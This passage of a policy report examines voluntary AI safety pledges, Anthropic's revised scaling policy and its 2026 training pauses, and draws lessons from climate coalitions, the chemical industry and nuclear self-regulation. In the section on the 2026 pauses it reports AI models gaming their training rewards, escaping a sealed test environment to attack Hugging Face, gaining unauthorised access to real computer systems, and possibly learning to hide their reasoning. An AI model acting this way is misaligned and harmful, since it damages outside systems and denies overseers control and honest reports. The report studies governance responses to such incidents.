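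- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade others to act, and this mostly had not happened.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

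Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It moved some stronger measures, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will publicly grade its progress towards them.

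The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw a broken promise, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports and roadmap but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed threshold justifies one small increase in risk after another.

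Williams and Freund, two researchers at the research centre GovAI, give a more sympathetic reading in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They point out that the old promise was never absolute. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that the company would pause. They also thought the old rule gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, and they preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. Yet they warn that other companies may copy the retreat without the added transparency, and that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be campaigning harder for regulation.

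Both sides accept that competition made the promise hard to keep, and disagree mainly about whether outsiders were entitled to rely on it. A company's own testimony is direct evidence of a cause, but this explanation is also convenient because it puts the blame on rivals and governments. Engadget linked the timing to a Pentagon pressure campaign that Anthropic's announcement does not mention.

The announcement does not mention the Seoul pledge either, although Anthropic promised in that pledge to withhold a model in extreme cases. Signatories may publicly change their approach, but it is unclear whether this allows them to abandon one of the pledge's own promises, and no secretariat exists to decide.

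Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. It has now committed to making a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same, though it can still decline to match more expensive ones.

Competition is a better explanation for why several leading developers retreated than for why they differ, because all of them face it. But it may explain a difference between the leaders and other companies. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. They suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a promise to stop at a dangerous threshold is easier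 to make if a company's models are far from reaching it.

### What prompted the pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had paused some of their training. These pauses are rare evidence of what developers do rather than what they write. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table also includes two earlier interventions that Anthropic disclosed at the same time.

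| When in 2026 | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Undid three days of a model's training | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were appearing faster than staff could fix them |
| Summer | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident, and a model that might have reached a critical threshold |
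| Summer | Anthropic | Paused outside hacking tests, and riskier training tasks for several weeks | Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |

After its models escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's own framework also mattered, because it requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many of Astra's workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard.

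But the framework had not been enough to prevent the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and use of models with tools, and that it needed to go beyond the current framework. So the incident seems to have prompted the first steps, and the framework some of the later ones.

Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents as well. It began looking for problems in its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed what had happened in theirs. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, so those checks would probably not have led to a pause. The April freeze, by contrast, came before the summer's incidents, and Anthropic mentions no public pressure for it. Staff had found that some training tasks rewarded cheating, and that the company had accidentally trained on some models' written reasoning,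 which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze, they flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

Neither company cited the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or the Frontier Model Forum as a reason for pausing. Staff may have had them in mind, but a company explaining why it paused would have good reason to mention a promise it was keeping. The public evidence therefore suggests that the companies paused mainly because of incidents, and secondarily because of their own rules and findings.

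The pauses do not show that Anthropic's old promise was unnecessary. They were partial and lasted weeks, whereas the old promise could have required the company to stop for as long as it lacked adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause, so neither company was slowing down entirely alone. Anthropic says that slowing down across the industry, unlike slowing down inside one company, requires coordination that others can verify, and that it wants such an arrangement as soon as possible.

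### The causes in order of evidence

The causes below are ranked by the strength of the evidence for them, strongest first, and not by the size of their effects, which nobody has measured.

1. **Incidents.** Two companies named specific events and changed specific practices within weeks. This explains when a developer acts better than why it does more than others.
2. **Competition.** Anthropic named it as a reason, and Google DeepMind wrote it into its rules. The evidence covers only a few companies, and their stated reasons may be self-serving.
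3. **Commercial interest.** It fits the differences between promises across 16 companies, but companies may simply find it easier to prove that they kept the profitable ones.
4. **Home country.** The gap between American and Chinese signatories is wide, but there are only three Chinese signatories and their government asks different things of them.
5. **Internal governance.** The April freeze is one good example of internal checks changing conduct. The scores add little because they come from the companies' own documents.
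6. **Place in the supply chain.** It clearly makes some promises irrelevant to some companies, but it does not explain the overall ranking.
7. **Date of signing.** The early White House signatories were the companies the pledge suited best, and the Seoul pledge shows no clear difference.
8. **Company resources.** Wealth fails to predict either set of scores, though a lack of money may still prevent a small developer from doing what the largest ones can.

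## What climate initiatives show about secretariats, budgets and monitoring

The Frontier Model Forum had only six members when Wang and colleagues scored the White House pledge, too few to tell whether its staff made a difference or willing companies simply joined. Climate policy offers many more cases, because governments, cities, companies and charities have announced hundreds of voluntary coalitions at United Nations climate conferences and similar summits over the past decade or so. Some have a secretariat, a budget and a monitoring system, while others have little beyond the text announced at launch.

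*Global Climate Action 2022* (Kuramochi, Chan et al., 2022) counted 601 of these climate initiatives launched since 2013, with more than 70,000 participations by cities, regions, businesses and other organisations, counting each participant once for every initiative it joined. AI has only a handful of collective pledges, too few for a comparison of this size. The climate initiatives also often began much like the Seoul commitments, with a host government gathering signatures for a summit.

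### How function-output fit works

A coalition that trains mayors and one that finances solar power have few results in common to compare. Researchers get round this with function-output fit, a score from 0 to 1 for how far an initiative's yearly outputs match the functions it claims. Global Data Lab's *Climate Cooperative Initiatives Database* sets out the method, which has four steps:

1. Read how the initiative describes itself and record its functions from a list of 12, such as training, campaigning, lobbying, funding and setting standards.
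2. Collect what the initiative produced in a given year and sort it into 26 types, such as research publications, public events, money raised and new infrastructure.
3. Look up in a fixed table which types of output fit each function.
4. Divide the number of functions with at least one fitting output by the number of functions the initiative claims.

A hypothetical coalition of ports claims four functions. In one year, it publishes a manual for harbour staff, maintains a website and helps organise a conference for scientists.

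| Function claimed | Outputs that would fit | What the coalition produced | Does the function count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Educational publications, public events | A manual | Yes |
| Campaigning | Campaign material, public events, a website or social media | A website | Yes |
| Funding | Money raised or distributed | Nothing | No |
| Setting standards | Published standards | Nothing | No |

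Two of the four functions the coalition claims count, so its score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The scientific conference adds nothing because it fits only knowledge functions, which the coalition does not claim. Ten more manuals would not raise the score either. But if the coalition removed funding and standards from its description of itself, the same year's work would score 1.0. A coalition can therefore raise its score by claiming fewer functions as well as by fulfilling more of them.

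The verbal labels for these scores are also rough. Global Data Lab puts 0.5 at the top of "medium low" in its table of score bands, but counts 0.5 or higher as medium-high or high in its summary of the method. An initiative with two functions can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so the label given to 0.5 can change how a large group of initiatives is classified.

The main limitation of function-output fit is that it measures activity, not emissions. The harbour staff may never use the manual, and the ports may burn as much fuel as before. Global Data Lab describes a full score as a precondition for reaching environmental goals, not proof of reaching them. Scores at the bottom of the scale are more informative, because an initiative that has produced nothing relevant to its purpose is unlikely to have had any effect.

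For some functions, even a working website counts as relevant output, but Kuramochi and colleagues found that roughly 60% of all initiatives were producing none. They counted 85% as still active, but a target dated 2022 or later could be enough to qualify, so an initiative could count as active without producing anything.

### What happened after the summits

Chan, Falkner and colleagues (2016), in *Effective and geographically balanced?*, followed 52 initiatives from the 2014 United Nations climate summit in New York. After just over a year, 29% had produced outputs that fitted all their main functions, and 36% had produced outputs that fitted some of their main functions. The remaining 35% had produced no outputs, or none that fitted their main functions. Over half of the 52 had no dedicated staff or secretariat, and only 44% had monitoring arrangements. Four of the 14 that aimed to raise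 or provide money had done so.

The results varied by subject. Nearly 90% of the energy initiatives had a full or partial fit, while 71% of those meant to make communities more resilient had produced no output at all. Organisation may be part of the reason. Two of the energy initiatives, the Africa Clean Energy Corridor and the SIDS Lighthouses Initiative, were part of the International Renewable Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, and could use its staff from the start. But two other strong performers in energy had been running before the summit. Chan and colleagues ask whether the initiatives that did well were just existing ones presented as new, but they cannot tell from their data.

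Chan and colleagues were most doubtful about statements and declarations, such as the New York Declaration on Forests and the Global Investor Statement on Climate Change. These are the nearest climate equivalent in form to the White House and Seoul pledges. Chan and colleagues thought that some had great potential to reduce emissions but were unlikely to achieve it with little follow-up.

Chan, Hale and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits*, compared 276 climate initiatives and found that those associated with more recent summits did no better than earlier ones. In a summary for Earth System Governance, a research network, they went further, writing that recent summits seem to perform worse. They wondered whether people had tired of summits, or whether the earlier initiatives had already done the easy things.

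The 2022 study also concluded that organisers can improve results by focusing on certain themes and requiring initiatives to meet a minimum standard of institutional robustness. This supports the view that a pledge needs an organisation, but such requirements, like the Forum's entry rules, may keep out weak coalitions without making any coalition more effective.

Newer climate initiatives do not seem much more robust than older ones. Kuramochi and colleagues compared 36 initiatives to cut emissions that started in 2021, most of them at the Glasgow climate conference, with older ones. Of the new group, 44% had dedicated staff or a secretariat, against 48% of the older ones, a difference of only one or two initiatives in a group of 36. The gap in monitoring was much wider. Only 25% of the new initiatives had it, against 51% of the older ones, a difference of about nine initiatives. Kuramochi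 and colleagues acknowledge that the new initiatives may have added monitoring later. Even so, those that already had staff had often not yet set up monitoring.

Global Data Lab's *CoAct Database*, a related collection, shows output effectiveness rising until 2018 and stagnating since, with fewer highly effective initiatives and more in the medium-to-low range. Global Data Lab observes that smaller initiatives with less money often lag, and that weak monitoring and loose control over members hold performance back. These may be real obstacles, but they explain the change after 2018 only if they worsened around then. Staffing differed little between the 2021 group and its predecessors, so there is little sign that a shortage of secretariats worsened.

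Other explanations fit the timing at least as well. Kuramochi and colleagues suggest that initiatives took the easy measures first and then had to turn to harder ones, and that the pandemic made in-person training and construction difficult. Outputs tied to a place, such as training sessions and new installations, had already begun to fall in 2019, while websites and publications declined only in 2020, and more slowly. A coalition that taught farmers in their fields would have lost points in those years however good its secretariat was, whereas one that published reports could keep working from home.

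### Do better-organised initiatives get further?

In *Ten Years of Paris Agreement*, Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma (2025) compared how climate initiatives were organised with how much progress they had made. All three work at the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian think tank. They studied 203 initiatives launched between 2015 and 2024 in which national governments were key actors, and sorted them by how far each had got.

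| Status | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Goal accomplished | The initiative has achieved its stated goals | 5% |
| Continuous engagement | It publishes regular updates on progress but has not yet reached its targets | 39% |
| Ad hoc engagement | It shows activity, but its updates are sporadic | 32% |
| Initial announcement only | It has published nothing since the launch | 6% |
| Stalled or inactive | No verifiable updates are readily available | 17% |

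The 5% looks worse than it is because about 76 of the 203 initiatives, or 37%, date from the conferences of 2023 and 2024, and few coalitions could reach a serious goal so soon. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, similarly argues in *Assessing intergovernmental climate initiatives* that existing assessment tools do not allow for how initiatives develop over time. It proposes expecting different things from a new pledge, an emerging effort and an established initiative.

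All 203 initiatives stated a general goal, but nearly 53% had no clearly defined target. Between 53% and 55% had organisational and monitoring arrangements, and only 28% had a budget. Manimaran and colleagues conclude that initiatives with these features make better progress. Over 70% of the continuously engaged initiatives had organisational and monitoring arrangements, while only 14% of the stalled ones had monitoring.

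Those percentages show how common monitoring is among initiatives that progressed or stalled, but someone designing a pledge wants to know how often initiatives with monitoring progress. We can estimate this roughly from the published shares if we take 54% as the overall share with monitoring and read "over 70%" as exactly 70%.

| | With monitoring (about 110 initiatives) | Without monitoring (about 93 initiatives) |
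|---|---|---|
| Continuous engagement | About 55 (50%) | About 24 (26%) |
| Stalled or inactive | About 5 (5%) | About 30 (32%) |

In these figures, initiatives with monitoring were about twice as likely to be continuously engaged and far less likely to have stalled. The difference is much too large to be due to chance in sampling.

But this result partly follows from how the categories are defined. Manimaran and colleagues call an initiative continuously engaged if it publishes regular updates, and stalled if they can find no verifiable ones. Monitoring gives an initiative something to publish every year, whereas an initiative that works hard but keeps no records will look stalled. The scoring of the White House pledge also counted silence as failure, but here monitoring is both the feature being studied and a source of the updates. A fairer test would sort initiatives by something that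 monitoring does not generate, such as money paid out or power stations closed.

The link between clear targets and success is similarly hard to interpret. About ten of the 203 initiatives (5%) had accomplished their goals. Of these, 80%, or about eight, had started with clear targets, compared with 47% of all 203. At that overall rate, about five of the ten would have had clear targets, and chance alone would produce eight or more about 4% of the time. Clear targets may well help people to focus, but they also make success easier to verify, because it is hard to certify that a coalition has finished if it promised only to "accelerate" something.

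In *Transnational Climate Governance Initiatives*, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2017) assessed whether the design of 109 initiatives made them fit to cut emissions. They used four criteria: a target for reducing emissions, an incentive to reduce them, a defined baseline, and a procedure for monitoring, reporting and verification. The baseline deserves more attention than it usually gets, because without a record of where each member started, even excellent monitoring shows only where members are now. The White House and Seoul pledges have no baseline.

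### From outputs to changes in behaviour

Manuals and progress reports matter only if someone acts differently because of them. Dzebo (2019), in *Effective governance of transnational adaptation initiatives*, studied 40 initiatives that help people cope with the effects of climate change. He read their documents, interviewed people in most of them, and rated each initiative high, medium or low on its outputs and, separately, on changes in the behaviour of the people or organisations it meant to influence.

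Twenty-five initiatives rated high on outputs, but only 15 of these also rated high on behaviour, so a high output score is a poor guide to whether anyone changed what they did. Southern Voices, a coalition of climate networks in poorer countries, was one of the 15. It published planning principles, which Guatemala then wrote into its national climate law. The Adaptation Learning Mechanism, by contrast, collected a lot of data on its website but showed no progress on the partnerships it had promised to build.

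The 15 successful initiatives had a good deal in common.

| Feature | How many of the 15 had it |
|---|---|
| Staff equal to at least five full-time posts | 15 |
| Strategic plans and systems for monitoring and evaluation | 15 |
| In operation since 2011 or earlier | 14 |
| Coordination with other initiatives on the same subject | 12 |
| Binding rules for partners | 3, and another 3 in some circumstances |

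This is the best climate evidence for organisational capacity, because it concerns behaviour and the pattern has no exceptions. It suggests that staff and monitoring may be necessary for success, but not that they are sufficient. The Cities Climate Finance Leadership Alliance, which brought together 40 public and private organisations, had a secretariat and several working groups but listed no outputs on its website. To learn how much difference staff make, one would also want to know how many of the 25 less successful initiatives had five or more staff.

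The obvious alternative explanation for the link between staff and success is age. Nearly all the successful initiatives had been running for more than five years, which gave them time both to hire people and to produce results. Initiatives that collapsed early may be missing from the database, which was compiled in 2017. Staff could also be a result of success, because donors renew their grants to coalitions that work.

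Most of the successful initiatives in the table had no binding rules, which gives some support to the case for light pledges, although Dzebo found that initiatives with binding rules tended to do better. It made no difference whether an initiative was independent or part of a larger international organisation. But having a well-known host was not enough to make an initiative succeed. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization led the Global Alliance for Climate-Smart Agriculture but supported it only with part of its own staff, and Dzebo attributes the alliance's weak results to the lack of a proper secretariat.

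Changed behaviour may still add little if it would have happened anyway. *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress* examined two coalitions of companies, which makes it a closer parallel to AI. Members of the Science Based Targets initiative set targets for cutting their emissions, and members of RE100 promise to use renewable electricity. The companies collectively met the goals of both, but how far this reduced emissions is doubtful. Most bought their renewable electricity through arrangements that tend to add little new capacity, so a company could meet its goal without causing a new wind farm to be built. The scores for the White House pledge likewise don't show whether AI developers would have done the same things without it.

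### Whether the organisation causes the progress

The climate studies agree that organised initiatives tend to look better, but this could happen even if secretariats had no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 100 initiatives have a promising plan. Whether or not they have staff, 80% of the promising initiatives will deliver and only 20% of the others will. Donors can recognise a good plan fairly well, so they pay for staff at 40 of the promising initiatives and 10 of the others.

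Of the 50 initiatives with staff, 34 deliver (68%), including 32 promising ones and two others. Of the 50 without staff, 16 deliver (32%), eight of each kind. Initiatives with staff would succeed more than twice as often, even though the staff had changed nothing. Real secretariats surely make some difference, but a selection effect of this size would be enough to produce a gap like the one Manimaran and colleagues found between initiatives with and without monitoring.

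As with the Forum's members, a before-and-after comparison would be a better test. The databases already record outputs by year. If they also recorded when each initiative hired its first staff or lost its funding, researchers could check whether outputs rose or fell afterwards.

The measures also overlap. *CoAct Database indices*, by Chan, Reyes de La Lanza and colleagues, explains how the CoAct database scores capacity and accountability. The capacity index averages six items: staff or a secretariat, an executive body, funders, a published governance structure, the number of participants and the concentration of leadership. An initiative with no staff could still score at least 0.5 if it had an executive body, a funder and a published governance structure. A link between capacity and effectiveness would therefore not show that the secretariat was responsible.

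Accountability overlaps with outputs even more directly. An initiative earns accountability points in proportion to the number of years in which it published a monitoring, annual or emissions report. An annual report also counts as a fitting output if the initiative claims to increase participation, as does an emissions report if it claims to carry out technical work on the ground. One document can raise both scores, so the two will tend to rise together regardless of any effect on the climate.

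The method strongly favours organisations when applied to AI. The Frontier Model Forum produces knowledge, spreads it and funds research. In 2025 it published technical reports, ran a website and awarded grants, so it would score 1.0 for those three functions even if it never checked on its members. The Seoul pledge exists to set norms. The database counts a publication only if the initiative itself issued it, rather than an individual partner. The pledge text would count in 2024, but the score would be zero after that because the pledge has no office to publish anything. Function-output fit would miss all the frameworks that signatories have published, even though the pledge was meant to produce them.

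### What carries over to AI

Climate initiatives offer some support for giving AI pledges a secretariat, mostly for work that signatories have to do together. If companies want a common template for risk reports or a shared test for biological dangers, somebody has to draft it, circulate it and keep it up to date. Coalitions that left such work to members' spare time have often produced little. By contrast, each company can publish its own framework alone, which may be why most Seoul signatories did so without a secretariat.

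Monitoring an AI pledge should take fewer people than monitoring a climate coalition, at least for checking documents. The Seoul pledge has 20 signatories, while the 601 climate initiatives average more than 100 participations each, and many of their participants are cities or firms that no journalist follows.

AI developers' conduct under a pledge is harder to check than a city's under a climate initiative. A city has little reason to hide how many buses it has replaced, but the staff of an AI pledge would need information that developers do not publish.

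Dzebo's finding about hosts carries over to AI more easily. If a coalition can do as well inside a larger body as outside it, the AI companies would not have to found a new institution. Some of the Glasgow initiatives have existing international organisations assess their progress each year, and the OECD already collects developers' reports under the Hiroshima code. The agriculture alliance's experience suggests that such a host should assign people to the pledge full time rather than add it to the duties of staff with other work.

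Kuramochi and colleagues want summit organisers to ask for evidence of progress or of the capacity to deliver, such as dedicated staff, regular reports and a credible budget, before featuring an initiative. The host of an AI summit could ask the same of the next pledge, but would have less bargaining power. A climate conference that turns away one coalition still has dozens of others to announce, whereas an AI summit without the leading developers has hardly any pledge to offer. The companies know this and could refuse to attend if the host demanded inspection.

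AI pledges also have less time to become effective than climate initiatives had. Fourteen of the 15 climate initiatives that Dzebo classed as successful had been running for more than five years. AI developers release new models every few months, so a secretariat that needed five years to become effective would be writing rules for systems very different from those its founders had in mind. This is a reason to borrow experienced staff and start with a narrow task that they can finish within a year.

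The biggest doubt about applying this evidence to AI companies is that most climate initiatives have different kinds of members. Only 11% of participants in the New York group of 2014 were businesses, and governments were central to all 203 initiatives in the study by Manimaran and colleagues. A city that installs efficient street lights saves on electricity and loses nothing to a neighbouring city that does not, whereas an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. Climate coalitions of competitors, such as the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, are a better guide to that problem than coalitions of cities, as are older schemes in which whole industries tried to regulate themselves.

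## What older schemes of industry self-regulation show about monitoring and sanctions

Like AI developers, the banks and other companies in some older schemes of self-regulation compete with each other. Four coalitions are useful to compare because they treated their members very differently. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, began with no outside checks and no working penalties. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear plants and passes its verdicts to people who can act on them. The Global Network Initiative has outsiders assess how technology companies respond to governments' demands. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had a secretariat and reporting rules, but could do little when its members wanted to leave.

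### Responsible Care without outside checks

The trade association now called the American Chemistry Council made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies. A company had to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but it chose its own targets. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. By then the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

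Members had an organisation behind their promises, with meetings, workshops and annual reports. But no one independent checked the reports, and members had little to fear from a bad one.

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American law requires all but the smallest plants to report their toxic emissions, whoever owns the plants. They used the reports from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members owned roughly a third of the plants.

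King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the size of accidental spill that triggers an emergency response, because the official register covers both chlorine gas and food colouring, and a simple total of pounds emitted would have been misleading. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant would normally emit given its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

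The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the others, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more, both because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and because they emitted more than similar companies in the same branch. This selection effect is the opposite of the one at the Frontier Model Forum. King and Lenox had predicted that heavy polluters would be more likely to join, because they have the most to gain from the cover of a respectable programme and the most to learn from better-run companies.

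After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis, which compared each company with itself over time. That analysis is a weak test, because only the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 could affect the result. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about whether the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

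The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began than before. But the acceleration came from companies outside the programme, and members improved no faster than before. Without comparing the two groups, an observer could easily have credited the programme with the faster decline. One interpretation King and Lenox offer is that campaigners and other outsiders turned their attention to non-members, which would mean that joining shielded a company from some of that attention.

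### Pollution and accidents

The study left two problems unresolved. First, companies may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, in which case the programme did not cause their slow progress. The second problem was the data on plant size. King and Lenox had employee numbers for 1996 and estimated many earlier figures from a production ratio that plants reported. According to an early version of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter this ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors tend to hide real effects.

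Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found better data on size and a way to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. A company joins Responsible Care as a whole, but it pollutes plant by plant. Suppose local officials in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining then becomes cheaper for Dow, because it has already done some of the work, but the officials have no influence over Dow's plant in Louisiana. If Dow joins for this reason and the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner, the programme is a likely cause. Using the circumstances of a company's other plants in this way meant assuming that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. That is debatable in a programme designed to spread good practice, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests of the assumption.

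*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership of the self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so an increase of that size is equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. An earlier version of the paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no effect on average and an increase of 7% to 9% in some calculations. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but none of these average estimates shows a benefit.

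The same two researchers found something quite different when they looked at accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. With another method, which matched members to similar non-members, they put the figure at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. On the same baseline that is a reduction of only about 15%, but even this would save $180 million a year. These are serious events. An accident at work is reportable if it kills at least one person or puts three in hospital, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

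So the programme may have made plants safer without making them cleaner. The compliance inequality set out earlier may explain why. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own staff and makes the news, so a company gains from preventing one and cannot easily hide one that happens. Steady emissions of a legal pollutant mostly harm other people. Advice from an association may be enough where companies already want the result and lack only the knowledge. This explanation fits the two findings, but neither study tested it, and the large gap between the two accident estimates is a reason not to rely on either.

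### Outside certification from 2005

The association changed the programme after the criticism. It had added a voluntary peer review in 1996, and in 2002 it announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. The industry replied to King and Lenox that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Certification started in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Auditors visit headquarters and plants, and members must renew the certificate every three years. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the change "remarkable" and contrasted it with other industries whose measures all appeared to be voluntary.

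Two studies tested whether third-party certification made a difference by comparing member plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed the emissions of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

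These results don't fit easily with the view that independent monitoring is what voluntary schemes lack, but they have several possible explanations. The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, not that its emissions are low, so a plant can pass while polluting as much as before. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), an early draft of the emissions study, also notes that government rules covered 13% of what Responsible Care required in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Non-members therefore had to do most of the same things, which left less room for certification to set members apart. Some companies may also have made their improvements between 2002 and 2005, when they knew that auditors were coming.

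The draft cites more encouraging research on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certificate. Two of the more systematic studies found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than other plants did. Outside audits of a management system can therefore be associated with better results, even if they had no noticeable association with them in the chemical industry's scheme.

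Joining a programme may also weaken the checks that a company already faces. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that government inspectors carried out fewer planned inspections at members' plants, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Planned inspections are not a response to recent wrongdoing at a plant, so regulators seem to have taken membership itself as a sign of good conduct. Yet on the evidence above, the programme's members were polluting more than comparable companies.

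### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor's fuel. By the end of 1980, every utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator that licenses and inspects the plants. INPO is a non-profit corporation with 22 members. The members' chief executives sit on its board, so the people who run INPO also answer for the plants it inspects. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar arrangement. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews INPO's work.

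INPO evaluates plants against standards that often exceed legal requirements. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit the site and produce a written report and an overall grade. INPO then checks that the company has corrected the faults. Members also send operating data throughout the year and lend employees to INPO. Besides any fees, each company therefore gives up the work of some of its experienced operators while they inspect its competitors.

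The public never sees the reports. INPO argues that plant workers speak frankly only because it uses what they tell it privately. But several parties with power over a plant do learn the results:

- Other chief executives. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO holds a closed session every year in which it shows the executives a ranking of companies from best to worst.
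- The industry's mutual insurer, which receives copies of the evaluation reports. Results affect what a member pays for insurance.
- The regulator, in some cases. If INPO discovers that a plant is breaking federal rules and the company has not reported it, INPO makes sure that the regulator finds out.

If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive first approaches the company's chief executive, then if necessary its board, and INPO may finally suspend the company's membership. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice gone further and revealed its own assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

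James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists grades, confidentiality, follow-up, industry pressure and insurance rates in his slides on why INPO works. Confidential monitoring can still put pressure on a company if the people who receive the findings can raise its costs or embarrass its chief executive in front of his peers. Certified chemical companies faced much less of this pressure because their certificates did not include rankings or pollution figures.

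### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants have a good record. Since Three Mile Island, they have had no accident on that scale, and INPO puts the median plant's capability factor, the share of its potential output that it is available to produce, above 93%. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, credits self-regulation with a surprising success. The title refers to executives' sense that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

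None of this evidence measures INPO's effect. Every utility joined within about a year, so there are no non-members to compare with, unlike in the chemical industry. The regulator also became stricter at the same time. After the accident it inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell. Its closer monitoring led to shutdowns lasting several years at some plants in the late 1980s, so plant managers had reason to be careful even without INPO.

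Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found INPO led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This appears to be Humera Khan's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Khan built a computer simulation of how utilities learn from INPO and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. A simulation can show how INPO might improve a plant, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions about learning, so they cannot replace a comparison of real plants.

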